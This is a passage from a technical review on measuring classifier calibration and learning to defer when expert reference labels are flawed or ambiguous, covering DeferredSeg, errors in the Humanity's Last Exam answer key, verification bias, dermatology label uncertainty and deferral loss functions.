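The remedy is to leave the tested reader out of the reference. With three readers, the other two agree on 68% of cases. On those cases, the tested reader and the classifier each match the agreed label 76.5% of the time, so the reader no longer has an unfair advantage. But this excludes about a third of the cases, probably including many of the hardest. With a fourth reader, the analyst could keep these cases by scoring each reader against the majority of the other three. The analyst must also score the classifier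 against the same reduced panel, or the comparison is unequal again. Agarwal and colleagues likewise left out each radiologist's own answers when they built their second reference for Collab-CXR.

Leaving a reader out does not remove errors that all the readers share. In the hospital example, the remaining radiologists would confirm every mistake made by the one left out.

### DeferredSeg and the CURVAS reference

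In *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the tested experts overlap with the reference. The system outlines organs in medical images and decides separately for each pixel whether to defer to an expert. It adds outputs to a segmentation network, one for the network itself and one for each expert, and uses the answer of whichever scores highest at that pixel. In the intended use, a clinician would correct only the regions that the system passes to her.

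For the tests with real clinicians, Tian and colleagues used outlines that the clinicians had drawn earlier. They also used STAPLE, a statistical method that merges several outlines into one and gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be reliable. On CURVAS, a set of abdominal CT scans, the reference merges the outlines of the same three clinicians who were tested as experts. On Chaksu, a set of retinal photographs, the reference also comes from a pool that includes the tested experts. On QUBIQ, which has brain and prostate scans, Tian and colleagues used three annotators as experts and merged the other annotators' outlines to make the reference.

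The table gives the overlap with the reference as a Dice score, in per cent. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. The network is MedSAM, a general medical segmentation model that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned for each task.

| Task | Who set the reference | Network alone | With one expert | With three experts | Pixels deferred, three experts |
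|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURVAS, kidney | The three tested clinicians | 90.7 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 5.9% |
| CURVAS, liver | The three tested clinicians | 93.1 | 93.6 | 95.8 | 5.3% |
| Chaksu | A pool that includes the tested clinicians | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 3.1% |
| QUBIQ, brain | Other clinicians | 83.2 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 3.4% |
| QUBIQ, prostate | Other clinicians | 94.8 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 7.9% |

The CURVAS reference merges three experts' outlines, so at least one expert should match it at every pixel. If all three agree, the reference follows them. If they disagree, one says "organ" and another says "not organ", so one of them must match. A system that always chose the right expert would therefore score 100%, even if all three had misjudged the same part of the kidney. On QUBIQ, all three tested experts can be wrong when judged against the other annotators.

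Deferral also improved the overlap on QUBIQ, so circularity cannot explain all of the benefit. It is unclear how much of the CURVAS gain circularity explains, because the datasets differ in organs, scans and annotators. A biased reference favours both DeferredSeg and PatchCorr, an earlier method that replaces uncertain patches of the image with an expert's outline, so it distorts a comparison between them less than a comparison with the network alone. Tian and colleagues gave PatchCorr the same clinician and the same share of pixels to correct as their one-expert version of DeferredSeg. PatchCorr scored 91.3 on the CURVAS kidneys and 92.4 on the livers, which is 3.2 and 1.2 points below DeferredSeg.

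Tian and colleagues disclose which references share annotators with the tested experts. A fairer test on CURVAS would use one clinician as the expert and the other two as the reference, then rotate the roles. However, the two reference clinicians would often disagree about pixels at the edges of an organ, which are the ones the system defers most often.

### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

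Specialists also write exams for language models, and the answer key to such an exam is a set of expert labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. It covers over a hundred subjects, and each question has one official answer.

The model is prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model then checks whether the answer matches the key and records the confidence, entering 100% if the first model gave none. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If the gap is 10 points for half the answers and 50 for the other half, the ECE is 30 and the root mean square is 36.

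The eight models in the original evaluation had calibration errors between 73% and 89%. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of questions correctly and had an error of 89%. Phan and colleagues took such figures as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error does not properly measure this. A model that invents every answer but reports 0% confidence in each has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right but reports 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

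Phan and colleagues' selection method probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 970. The filter removes the 776 questions that models can answer and keeps 194 sound questions along with all 30 faulty ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to 13%.

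Expert review did not fully make up for this. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Later checks produced several estimates of the damage:

- The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers, and released a smaller set of vetted questions.
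- Phan and colleagues had experts review a sample of 200 questions and let the question writers reply. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public key. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.
- Zhai and colleagues went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the written explanation, which does not affect a model's score.

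These percentages measure different things. An expert who disagrees with an answer key may be wrong, and in several cases a reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. But even the lowest estimate is large enough to affect a calibration score.

### What correcting the key did to calibration

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after their revisions. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose wording or official answer they changed. All figures are calibration errors in per cent.

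| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 74 | 45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

Across all questions, the revisions lowered calibration error by 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 points and its calibration error fell by 9, which is roughly what one would expect if its confidence hardly changed and more of its answers were marked correct. The models still had calibration errors of 32% or more, so faulty questions explain only part of their apparent overconfidence.

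On the changed questions, the models' accuracy rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. GPT-5.2 reached 52% on these questions, compared with 43% on the whole revised exam. This fits the selection argument, because an easy question could pass the original filter if its answer key was wrong, and correcting the key makes it easy again.

Another possible explanation is that the revision favoured some models. Zhai and colleagues used language models to find suspicious questions and propose repairs. If a model's answer influenced the new key, similar models would match it more often, just as a reader more often matches a majority that includes her own vote. Human experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues did not treat agreement among models as proof. But the researchers work at Alibaba and tested one of its models, so an outside check of the revisions would be valuable.

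These HLE figures date from February 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), published in July, tested models on a different set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%. *ConfidenceBench* treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although the score measures more than calibration.

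### Why wrong keys matter more for better models

Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, and a model is right on 95% of questions and always states a confidence of 95%. If it never happens to give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, it agrees with the key on

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

of the questions, or 85.5%. The model is perfectly calibrated but appears overconfident by 9.5 percentage points. A model that was just as accurate but stated 85.5% would get a calibration error of zero.

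The table repeats the calculation for other perfectly calibrated models.

| True accuracy and stated confidence | Agreement with the key | Apparent overconfidence | Share of apparent mistakes due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 5 points | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 8 points | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 9.5 points | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 9.9 points | 91% |

The wrong answers in the key have little effect on the weakest model's score because most of its apparent mistakes are real, but nine in ten of the strongest model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Once models are more accurate than the people who wrote the key, an exam mostly measures how often the models repeat those people's errors. A model can score above 90% on this exam only if it reproduces some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key during training.

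In a deferral test, an expert who shares the misconceptions of the people who wrote the answer key would match its wrong answers and appear more accurate than she is. A system that compared her accuracy with the model's would then defer to her on questions that the model had answered correctly.

Models' confidence might help to find the faults. When Zhai and colleagues corrected badly worded questions, the models' average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points. If a question is well worded but the key gives the wrong answer, analysts cannot detect the error from a model's confidence alone, though a confident disagreement with the key is a good reason to check it again. Analysts should also recheck a random sample of questions on which models agree with the key, because if they recheck only the disagreements, nearly every correction will favour the models.

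### Doctors biopsy suspicious cases

Independent tests have their own weakness in medicine, because doctors mostly order them for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 200 moles a 30% probability of being melanoma, and 60 of them are, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on these moles. Doctors biopsy the 76 moles that look suspicious and find 48 melanomas. The other 12 melanomas are among the 124 moles that nobody tests.

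If the benchmark includes only the biopsied moles, 48 of 76, or 63%, are melanomas, and the classifier's predictions appear 33 points too low. If it includes all the moles and treats those without a biopsy as benign, melanomas make up 48 of 200, or 24%, and the predictions appear 6 points too high. So the classifier can look underconfident or overconfident depending on how the analyst handles the missing biopsies.

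The doctors' results are distorted as well. They recognised 48 of the 60 melanomas, or 80%, but on the biopsied moles they appear to have found every one. A melanoma that a doctor misses never enters the benchmark, because she does not order a biopsy. The biopsy results may be independent of her opinion, but she used that opinion to choose which moles to biopsy. A deferral test on these moles would overstate her accuracy, much as a reference she had helped to set would.

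One solution is to test a random sample of the cases that doctors would normally leave alone. If they biopsied a quarter of the 124 other moles, they would find about 3 melanomas among 31. Counting each of those four times gives 12, which brings the estimated total to the correct 60 of 200. Few patients would agree to have a harmless-looking mole cut out for this purpose, so researchers more often rely on follow-up, as in HAM10000 and some breast-screening studies. Follow-up takes months or years, and patients who don't return have no label.

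A biopsy result also depends partly on opinion, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue. The three pathologists who labelled the Chaoyang colon slides disagreed on many of them. But a pathologist can see cells that a dermatologist looking at a photograph cannot, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In other fields, the decision determines whether anybody learns the outcome. Leitão and colleagues give three examples of this selective labels problem: a purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it, a borrower can default on a loan only if the bank granted it, and a defendant can be rearrested while on bail only if a judge granted bail.

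If a fraud analyst declines a purchase that the classifier would have accepted, no outcome shows which of them was right. The fraud she lets through is discovered, but her false alarms are not. Leitão and colleagues conclude that standard learning to defer cannot handle such selective labels.

Some comparisons are still possible. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 purchases, assigned at random, and each declines 50. If the first turns out to have accepted 6 fraudulent purchases and the second 10, the first is probably better, even though nobody knows how many of the declined purchases were fraudulent. The comparison is harder if the first analyst declined 80, because she let less fraud through but perhaps turned away more honest customers. Choosing between the two would then require deciding how bad each kind of error is.

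The random assignment also matters. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts may see only about 5% of purchases, those on which the classifier is least confident. An analyst's record on these purchases is weak evidence of how she would do on the rest.

They also describe two ways to work around the missing labels. The first replaces labels with rewards. A declined purchase earns nothing, an accepted honest one earns revenue, and an accepted fraud causes a loss. This avoids guessing the missing outcomes, but the system learns which decisions were profitable rather than how probable fraud was, so this method cannot test calibration. The second fills in missing labels where experts agree. This may be sensible in practice, but it relies again on expert agreement, which outcome labels were meant to avoid.

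### Questions with no independent test

For some questions, nobody can obtain an independent answer. Phan and colleagues included questions based on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which an outside reviewer can hardly check. Some of their multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

Among the HLE questions that did not pass Zhai and colleagues' first check, the official answer remained uncertain for about 4% of those in mathematics, but for between two thirds and three quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities. The researchers attempted repairs mainly in fields where experts could reproduce an answer.

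A benchmark restricted to answers with independent support would therefore contain a lot of mathematics and little history or law. A model can be well calibrated in one subject and not in another. *ConfidenceBench* found that nearly all the models it tested were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics, while spatial and word-lookup questions produced severe overconfidence. A good score on the questions that are easiest to verify could be a misleading guide to performance on the others.

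## Whether disagreement is error or ambiguity, and why it changes the score

Without an independent test, an analyst has to decide whether to correct the experts' answers or predict them. This choice can determine whether recalibration looks like an improvement or a mistake.

### Two reversals

Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with three clusters of points. All annotators choose class 0 in one outer cluster and class 2 in the other. In the middle cluster, 70% choose class 1 and 30% choose class 2, so the majority label there is always class 1. They trained a small network on the majority labels, then applied temperature scaling using held-out majority labels.

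Hanada and Futami used CIFAR-10N, which adds three people's answers to the original label of each CIFAR-10 photograph. They reduced the ten classes to "animal" and "vehicle" and took the probability of "animal" from CLIP, an existing image model. They then recalibrated that probability by binning, with the average of the three answers as the target.

| Data | Target of recalibration | ECE against that target | ECE against another reference |
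|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | Majority labels | Fell from 3.25% to 1.11% | Rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against the label distribution |
| CIFAR-10N | Average of three people's answers | Fell from 2.83% to 0.45% | Rose against the original labels |

In the three-cluster data, the fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network's probabilities more extreme. This fits the majority labels but not the annotators' votes in the middle cluster, where only 70% choose class 1. If that cluster holds a third of the cases and the network is nearly certain there, the 30-point gap adds about 10 points to the ECE, close to the measured 9.64%. Two other recalibration methods gave ECEs of 9.65% and 9.70%, so the problem came from the labels rather than from temperature scaling.

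On CIFAR-10N, annotators' mistakes probably explain the reversal. Suppose a bin contains only photographs of animals, and annotators label 96% of them correctly. Binning then outputs a 0.96 probability of "animal", which matches the annotators' answers but is 4 points too low, because every photograph shows an animal. When Hanada and Futami corrected for the annotators' error rates, the ECE against the original labels improved, while the ECE against the annotators' average answers rose to 4.29%.

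Both sets of results can be correct because the scores measure different things. ECE against majority labels compares a model's confidence in a class with the chance that most annotators choose it, and ECE against the label distribution compares that confidence with the chance that a randomly chosen annotator does. ECE against the original labels is meant to compare it with the chance that the class is correct.

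We cannot tell from votes alone how the share of experts who choose a label relates to the chance that the label is correct. Suppose that 70% of radiologists see pneumonia on each X-ray in some group. Perhaps every patient has pneumonia, and each radiologist has a 30% chance of missing it. Or perhaps 70% of the patients have pneumonia, but the X-rays don't contain enough information to identify them, and the radiologists guess in that proportion. The votes would look the same in both cases, however many radiologists took part. But a classifier that outputs 0.7 for each of these X-rays is 30 percentage points too low in the first case and calibrated in the second.

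Ambiguity also affects experts' scores. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when reference labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split 50/50 on a case, an expert and a coin toss each match a randomly chosen colleague half of the time. If they split 90/10, the expert matches the colleague 82% of the time, while the coin still matches 50% of the time. An expert's low score in a deferral test may therefore be due more to ambiguous cases than to a lack of skill.

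### When pathologists read the same slide again

When a pathologist reads the same slide twice and changes her diagnosis, a difference in training between two people can't explain the change. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who re-read breast biopsies six months after their first report. They agreed with their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancers still confined to the milk ducts), and only 53% of benign lesions with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

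A single reading is thus a fairly stable label for invasive cancer but a very unstable one for atypia. A benchmark that used one pathologist's reading as the reference for atypia would penalise a classifier for failing to predict an answer that the pathologist herself might not repeat. But re-reading doesn't show why the answer changed. She may have overlooked something on one occasion, or the tissue may be so close to the border between two categories that either answer is reasonable.

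*How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?* tested whether pathologists' personal habits explain their disagreement. Ki-67 is a protein found in dividing cells, and pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells that stain for it. Fifteen pathologists assessed three grade 2 breast cancers twice, four months apart. One laboratory had stained all the slides, so differences in staining could not explain the results.

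The pathologists disagreed about as much the second time, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers then used three other tumours to work out how far each pathologist tended to be above or below the group average, and corrected the estimates for this. The spread remained high, although the correction should have removed most of it if some pathologists simply counted high and others low. The study is small, though, and the kappas probably understate agreement because three tumours of the same grade differ little.

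### Discussion, shared criteria and outcomes

Agreement after discussion doesn't always mean a case had a clear answer. The retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study had to keep discussing each disputed image until all three agreed, so they could not leave even an ambiguous image unresolved.

Experts can also agree on criteria before they start labelling. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares three studies of borderline breast lesions, by Rosai, Jain et al. and Schnitt et al. Only Schnitt et al. gave the pathologists standardised criteria and training beforehand.

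| Study | Pathologists | Standardised criteria and training | Cases on which all agreed | Cases on which at least all but one agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosai | 5 | No | 0% | 20% |
| Jain and colleagues | 9 | No | 32% | 52% |
| Schnitt and colleagues | 6 | Yes | 58% | 71% |

The pathologists with shared criteria agreed most often, which suggests that some of the disagreement elsewhere came from different conventions. The studies used different slides, and unanimity is harder to reach with nine pathologists than with six, so the table can't show how much the criteria helped. Even with shared criteria, the six pathologists were not unanimous on 42% of cases.

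Patients' later health provides little help in deciding who was right about these lesions. The same review lists studies that followed patients after surgery for early breast cancer. In one, Goldstein and colleagues found that cancer returned in the same breast in 3 of 54 patients whose tissue had shown atypical ductal hyperplasia, a borderline lesion, and in none of the 36 others. Fowble and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with recurrence in 1 of 99 patients with the lesion and 17 of 329 without it. Recurrence is rare and has many other causes, so it can't show which pathologist read a particular slide correctly.

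Researchers often fall back on expert opinion for this reason, even in pathology. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reviews 13 studies of how consistently pathologists diagnose breast lesions. In one, 87 pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240 cases, and researchers compared their answers with an expert panel's consensus. Such a study measures how much ordinary pathologists differ from the panel, but not how often the panel is wrong.

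### Missing information in skin photographs

Some dermatology labels are plainly wrong. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find suspicious images in six skin-image datasets and had several dermatologists check them. The dermatologists confirmed label errors and also found irrelevant images and near duplicates. Such errors can be explained without ambiguity, and correcting them improves a benchmark however its labels are interpreted.

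Other disagreements seem to arise because the photographs show too little. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases from SCIN, a collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case, and all three considered the images good enough to grade in only 318 (44%). In the other 398, at least one dermatologist did not mark the images as gradable, so a forced diagnosis would have involved a lot of guessing.

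The format of the public labels made it hard to tell which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, so the comparison of AI models with individual dermatologists used only 78 cases. These had more diagnoses per case and lower dermatologist confidence than the 240 gradable cases left out. Scores on the 78 cases therefore probably understate how often dermatologists agree on gradable photographs in general.

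Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, asked two board-certified dermatologists to explain other dermatologists' disagreements. The two saw the images, basic patient information such as age and sex, and the diagnoses given. They attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few to mistakes, such as ignoring the patient information. The exercise was informal and used cases with particularly uncertain labels, so it is weak evidence about the whole dataset. In the retinopathy study, by contrast, many of the differences came from missed lesions. The balance between error and ambiguity seems to vary with the task and with what the experts can see.

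### Scoring a dermatology model against many possible labels

Stutz and colleagues argue that if the reference label is uncertain, a model's score should be uncertain too. Their dataset covers 419 skin conditions. Each case has three photographs and diagnoses from several dermatologists, who could rank more than one condition by likelihood, with ties allowed.

Earlier work turned these ranked lists of conditions into one reference label. A condition gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and the condition with the most points becomes the label. In one case with six dermatologists, hemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) gets 3.5 points and melanoma gets 3.3, if tied conditions all receive full points for their rank. The label is therefore "hemangioma", although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and one of those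 five listed only melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many possible ones:

1. They use a statistical model to convert the dermatologists' lists into a range of possible "plausibilities", each of which is a probability distribution over the 419 conditions.
2. They draw 1,000 sets of plausibilities for each case. An adjustable reliability setting controls how much the draws vary. With high reliability, they stay close to the dermatologists' combined answer.
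3. They note the most plausible condition in each draw. Annotation certainty is the share of draws in which the most frequent winner comes first.
4. They score the classifier against the winner in every draw and average the results. They call this uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

They tried two statistical models for the first step. One varies the point totals at random. The other, a Plackett–Luce model, treats each dermatologist's list as a series of picks in which more plausible conditions tend to come first.

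In the melanoma example, two classifiers each named three possible conditions. Both lists included hemangioma, so both would count as right against the single label. Only classifier B's list included melanoma, a difference that would matter a great deal to a patient with melanoma. Classifier A's list contained the winning condition in 70% of the Plackett–Luce draws and 52% of the draws from the points model, while B's did so in 100% and 99%.

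In the dermatology dataset, at a medium reliability setting, annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases, whereas in CIFAR-10H it was below 99% for only 178 of the 10,000 photographs. Scores against a single label were typically too high. A classifier's top-three accuracy on the dermatology cases also varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws of the labels, so a smaller difference between two models might depend on which of several defensible labels the analyst used.

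The ranking of the four classifiers changed when Stutz and colleagues used a stricter measure, set accuracy. It requires the classifier's top two or three conditions to be the same as the top two or three in the draw, not just to include the draw's top condition. All four classifiers did far worse on it because their second and third choices were often poor. The change in ranking is good evidence that model selection depends on how a benchmark treats the less likely diagnoses, but weaker evidence that label uncertainty alone reorders models, because the stricter measure is also harder to meet.

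Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases remained uncertain. Accuracy on high-risk cases is a common measure of safety, but the dermatologists' lists for many cases included conditions from more than one risk group. Whether such a case is included in the high-risk test depends on which label is drawn for it.

The method has two main weaknesses. First, its scores depend on the choice of statistical model and on a reliability setting whose right value nobody knows, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of settings. Second, it does not separate error from ambiguity. If thousands of dermatologists split 60/40 on a case, the same condition would rank first in nearly every draw, and annotation certainty would be close to 100% even though the case is plainly contested. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy would then be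 almost the same as accuracy against the majority vote. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and offer set accuracy as a partial remedy.

### Predicting disagreement directly

A hospital might want to know which cases doctors are likely to disagree on before it asks several of them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, compared two ways of predicting this. The usual method first trains a classifier to predict the diagnosis and then calculates an uncertainty score from its probabilities. Their method trains a model to predict the uncertainty score directly from the patient's data. The score can be, for example, the chance that two doctors disagree:

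D = 1 − Σ_c π_c²,

where π_c is the share of doctors who choose diagnosis c. If doctors split 70/30, D is 0.42, and if they are unanimous, it is 0.

Direct prediction worked better on a large medical imaging task, and Raghu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for it. The two-step method can fail when doctors see a small detail that the classifier can't detect. Suppose the doctors unanimously call half of a group of scans positive and the other half negative, but the classifier outputs 0.5 for every scan. The two-step method calculates a disagreement of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, although the doctors never disagree. A model trained on the actual disagreements would learn to output 0 for every scan, even though it couldn't distinguish the positive scans from the negative ones.

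Classifiers can be unsure about cases that people find easy, which may help explain why Bisharat and colleagues found that a classifier's uncertainty was little better than chance at identifying contested comments.

The success of direct prediction also suggests that disagreement depends on the case. If it came only from lapses of attention equally likely on every scan, no model could predict it from the scan. But a high predicted disagreement doesn't show whether half the doctors would overlook a faint fracture or nobody can tell what a shadow is. A second doctor may well find the fracture, while the shadow probably requires another kind of test. A system meant to decide who gets a second opinion would have to distinguish these cases.

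### How to settle the question for a particular dataset

Dataset creators could find out why their experts disagree by collecting more evidence. The table shows what they would expect to see if one cause accounted for most of the disagreement.

| Main cause | Same expert reads the case again | Experts discuss the case | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversights | She often changes her answer | Somebody points out a missed sign and the others accept it | Usually confirms the answer reached after discussion |
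| Different conventions | She repeats her answer | They agree on a rule, or each keeps her own | May not help, because the dispute is about a definition |
| Too little information | She may change her answer | They remain unsure or ask for more information | Finds both positive and negative cases among those that look alike |

Repeat readings are the cheapest of the three. Suppose experts split 70/30 on a group of cases, so that two randomly chosen experts agree 58% of the time. If each expert follows a fixed convention, she should repeat her own answer nearly 100% of the time when she rereads the cases. If every expert wavers between the two answers at the same 70/30 rate, she should repeat it only about 58% of the time. A figure in between would suggest a mixture. The readings need to be far enough apart for her to forget her first answers.

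Adjudication records are useful only if they contain the experts' first answers and the reason for each change. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a dissenter noticed their own mistake or gave in to a senior colleague. Showing the experts the patient's history after the first reading would also help. If they then agree much more often, the image alone contained too little information.

The strongest evidence comes from an independent test on a subset of cases, where such a test exists. Suppose researchers pick 100 cases at random from those that about 70% of the experts labelled "positive", and obtain a biopsy result or reliable follow-up for each. If 95 are positive, most of the dissenters were wrong, and the researchers should correct the labels for error. If about 70 are positive, the label distribution happens to match the real risk for these cases. If only 30 are positive, neither the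 majority label nor the label distribution is a safe reference for a diagnosis. With 100 cases, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to tell these results apart. The researchers would have to repeat the check at other levels of agreement, because a 90/10 split may have a different cause.

If no such test exists and the other evidence is mixed, the creators can release every expert's answers, and analysts can report calibration against both the corrected labels and the label distribution. A recalibration method that improves both scores is safer than one that improves only the score it was fitted to.

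## How a classifier learns when to defer

The ideal deferral rule compares the classifier's probability of being right on each case with the expert's. A working system has to estimate both probabilities from past examples. The expert's is usually harder to estimate, because the system has to predict how a person will do on a case she hasn't yet seen.

### Two designs and the data they need

In the joint design, one network has an output for each class and an extra output for "defer". For a chest X-ray, the outputs might be "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer", and the system chooses the option with the highest output. The network learns to classify and to defer in a single round of training.

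In the router design, developers train a classifier in the usual way and then leave it unchanged. They train a second model, the router, to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

The joint design needs a reference label and an expert prediction for every training case. A router needs expert predictions only for the cases used to train it, so the classifier can learn from a much larger set of cases that the expert never saw. This helps considerably when most cases have a label but few have a prediction from the expert.

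Joint training helps because it lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary between classes. The expert is always right on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, while a jointly trained one can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The benefit should be smaller for a classifier flexible enough to fit both groups. A specialised classifier may also do badly on the larger group if the expert is unavailable.

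### The loss of Mozannar and Sontag

The aim is to minimise the system's errors, but an error count changes in jumps, and networks learn by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute. For one case with reference label y and expert prediction m, it is

loss = −log p_y − [m = y] log s.

Here p_y is the output for the correct class and s is the defer output. The bracket [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. All the outputs, including s, are positive and add up to 1.

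The first term is the ordinary log score, which pushes up p_y, the output for the correct class. The second pushes up s, the defer output, but only on cases the expert got right. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and raising p_y leaves less for s.

To see why minimising this loss gives the ideal rule, consider all the cases that look alike to the network. Let η_k be the share of them that belong to class k, and q the expert's chance of being right. The average loss is

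−Σ_k η_k log p_k − q log s.

The class shares add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + q. A weighted sum of logs like this one is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

p_k = η_k / (1 + q) and s = q / (1 + q).

Every output has the same denominator, so the defer output is the largest exactly when q is larger than every η_k, which is the ideal rule.

Suppose 70% of a group of similar X-rays show pneumonia and the radiologist is right on 85% of the group. The weights for pneumonia, no pneumonia and deferral are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.85. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives the best outputs, which are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46. The defer output is the highest, so the classifier sends the X-rays to the radiologist.

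Researchers call such a loss consistent, meaning that a flexible enough network with unlimited data would reach the ideal rule. Consistency does not show how well the loss works on a few thousand X-rays. Mozannar and Sontag also tried multiplying the first term by a number α on cases the expert gets right. A value below 1 makes the classifier concentrate on the expert's mistakes. This improved their results, but the proof of consistency covers only α = 1.

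### When the expert's estimated chance exceeds 100%

Rearranging s = q / (1 + q) gives an estimate of the expert's chance of being right:

q = s / (1 − s).

In the X-ray example, dividing 0.46 by 0.54 recovers the 85%. Since q cannot exceed 1, the ideal s never exceeds 0.5, but the network can still output a larger value. For example, s = 0.6 gives q = 1.5, which is not a probability. Small errors in s also grow in the conversion. If the network outputs 0.51 for the X-rays instead of 0.46, the estimate rises from 85% to 104%.

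In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The expert's estimated chance of being right was above 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test photographs. Capping these estimates at 1 left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.58%. The system then reported no risk of expert error on those photographs, although the expert was wrong at least a quarter of the time on every class.

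The system may still defer the right cases, because it compares s with the class outputs and does not use q. A benchmark that reports only system accuracy can therefore miss the fault. The estimate matters if a user reads it, or if the system has to subtract the price of the expert's time before making that comparison.

Using s itself as the estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the ideal s for a perfect expert is only 0.5. With an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on three, this gave an ECE of 37%. Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's confidence after training, but Verma and Nalisnick know of no general way to do the same for this estimate, because the outputs depend on one another.

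### One-vs-all and the asymmetric softmax

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to turn the task into separate yes/no questions: is this class 1, is this class 2, and so on, and is the expert right? Each question has its own output between 0 and 1. With u_k for class k and v for the expert, the loss is

loss = −log u_y − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − u_k) − [m = y] log v − [m ≠ y] log(1 − v).

The last two terms are the log score for a forecast of whether the expert will be right. They are optimal when v = q, so no conversion is needed. This loss is also consistent.

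In the test with the 75% and 20% expert, one-vs-all lowered the ECE of the expert's estimated accuracy from 7.58% to 3.01%. Verma and Nalisnick also used the skin-lesion images of HAM10000, with a second network as the expert. This network received patient details that the classifier did not, and was right on 74% of cases. The distance between the distributions of its predicted and true error rates was 8.0 with one-vs-all and 26.7 with the original loss. System accuracy with one-vs-all was about as good as with the original loss or better.

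The drawback is that each class output is a separate estimate, so the outputs need not add up to 1. The system can report its confidence in the most likely diagnosis, but not a probability distribution over all the diagnoses.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) shows that a loss that treated "defer" as just another class caused probability estimates above 1. Softmax, the conversion of raw scores into probabilities, was not the cause. The paper proves that any such symmetric loss allows these estimates, including a symmetric version of one-vs-all.

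Their asymmetric softmax treats the defer output differently. Let e_k be the exponential of the raw score for class k, e_d the same for "defer", and R the sum of the e_k over all classes except the top one. Then

probability of the top class = e_top / (e_top + R),
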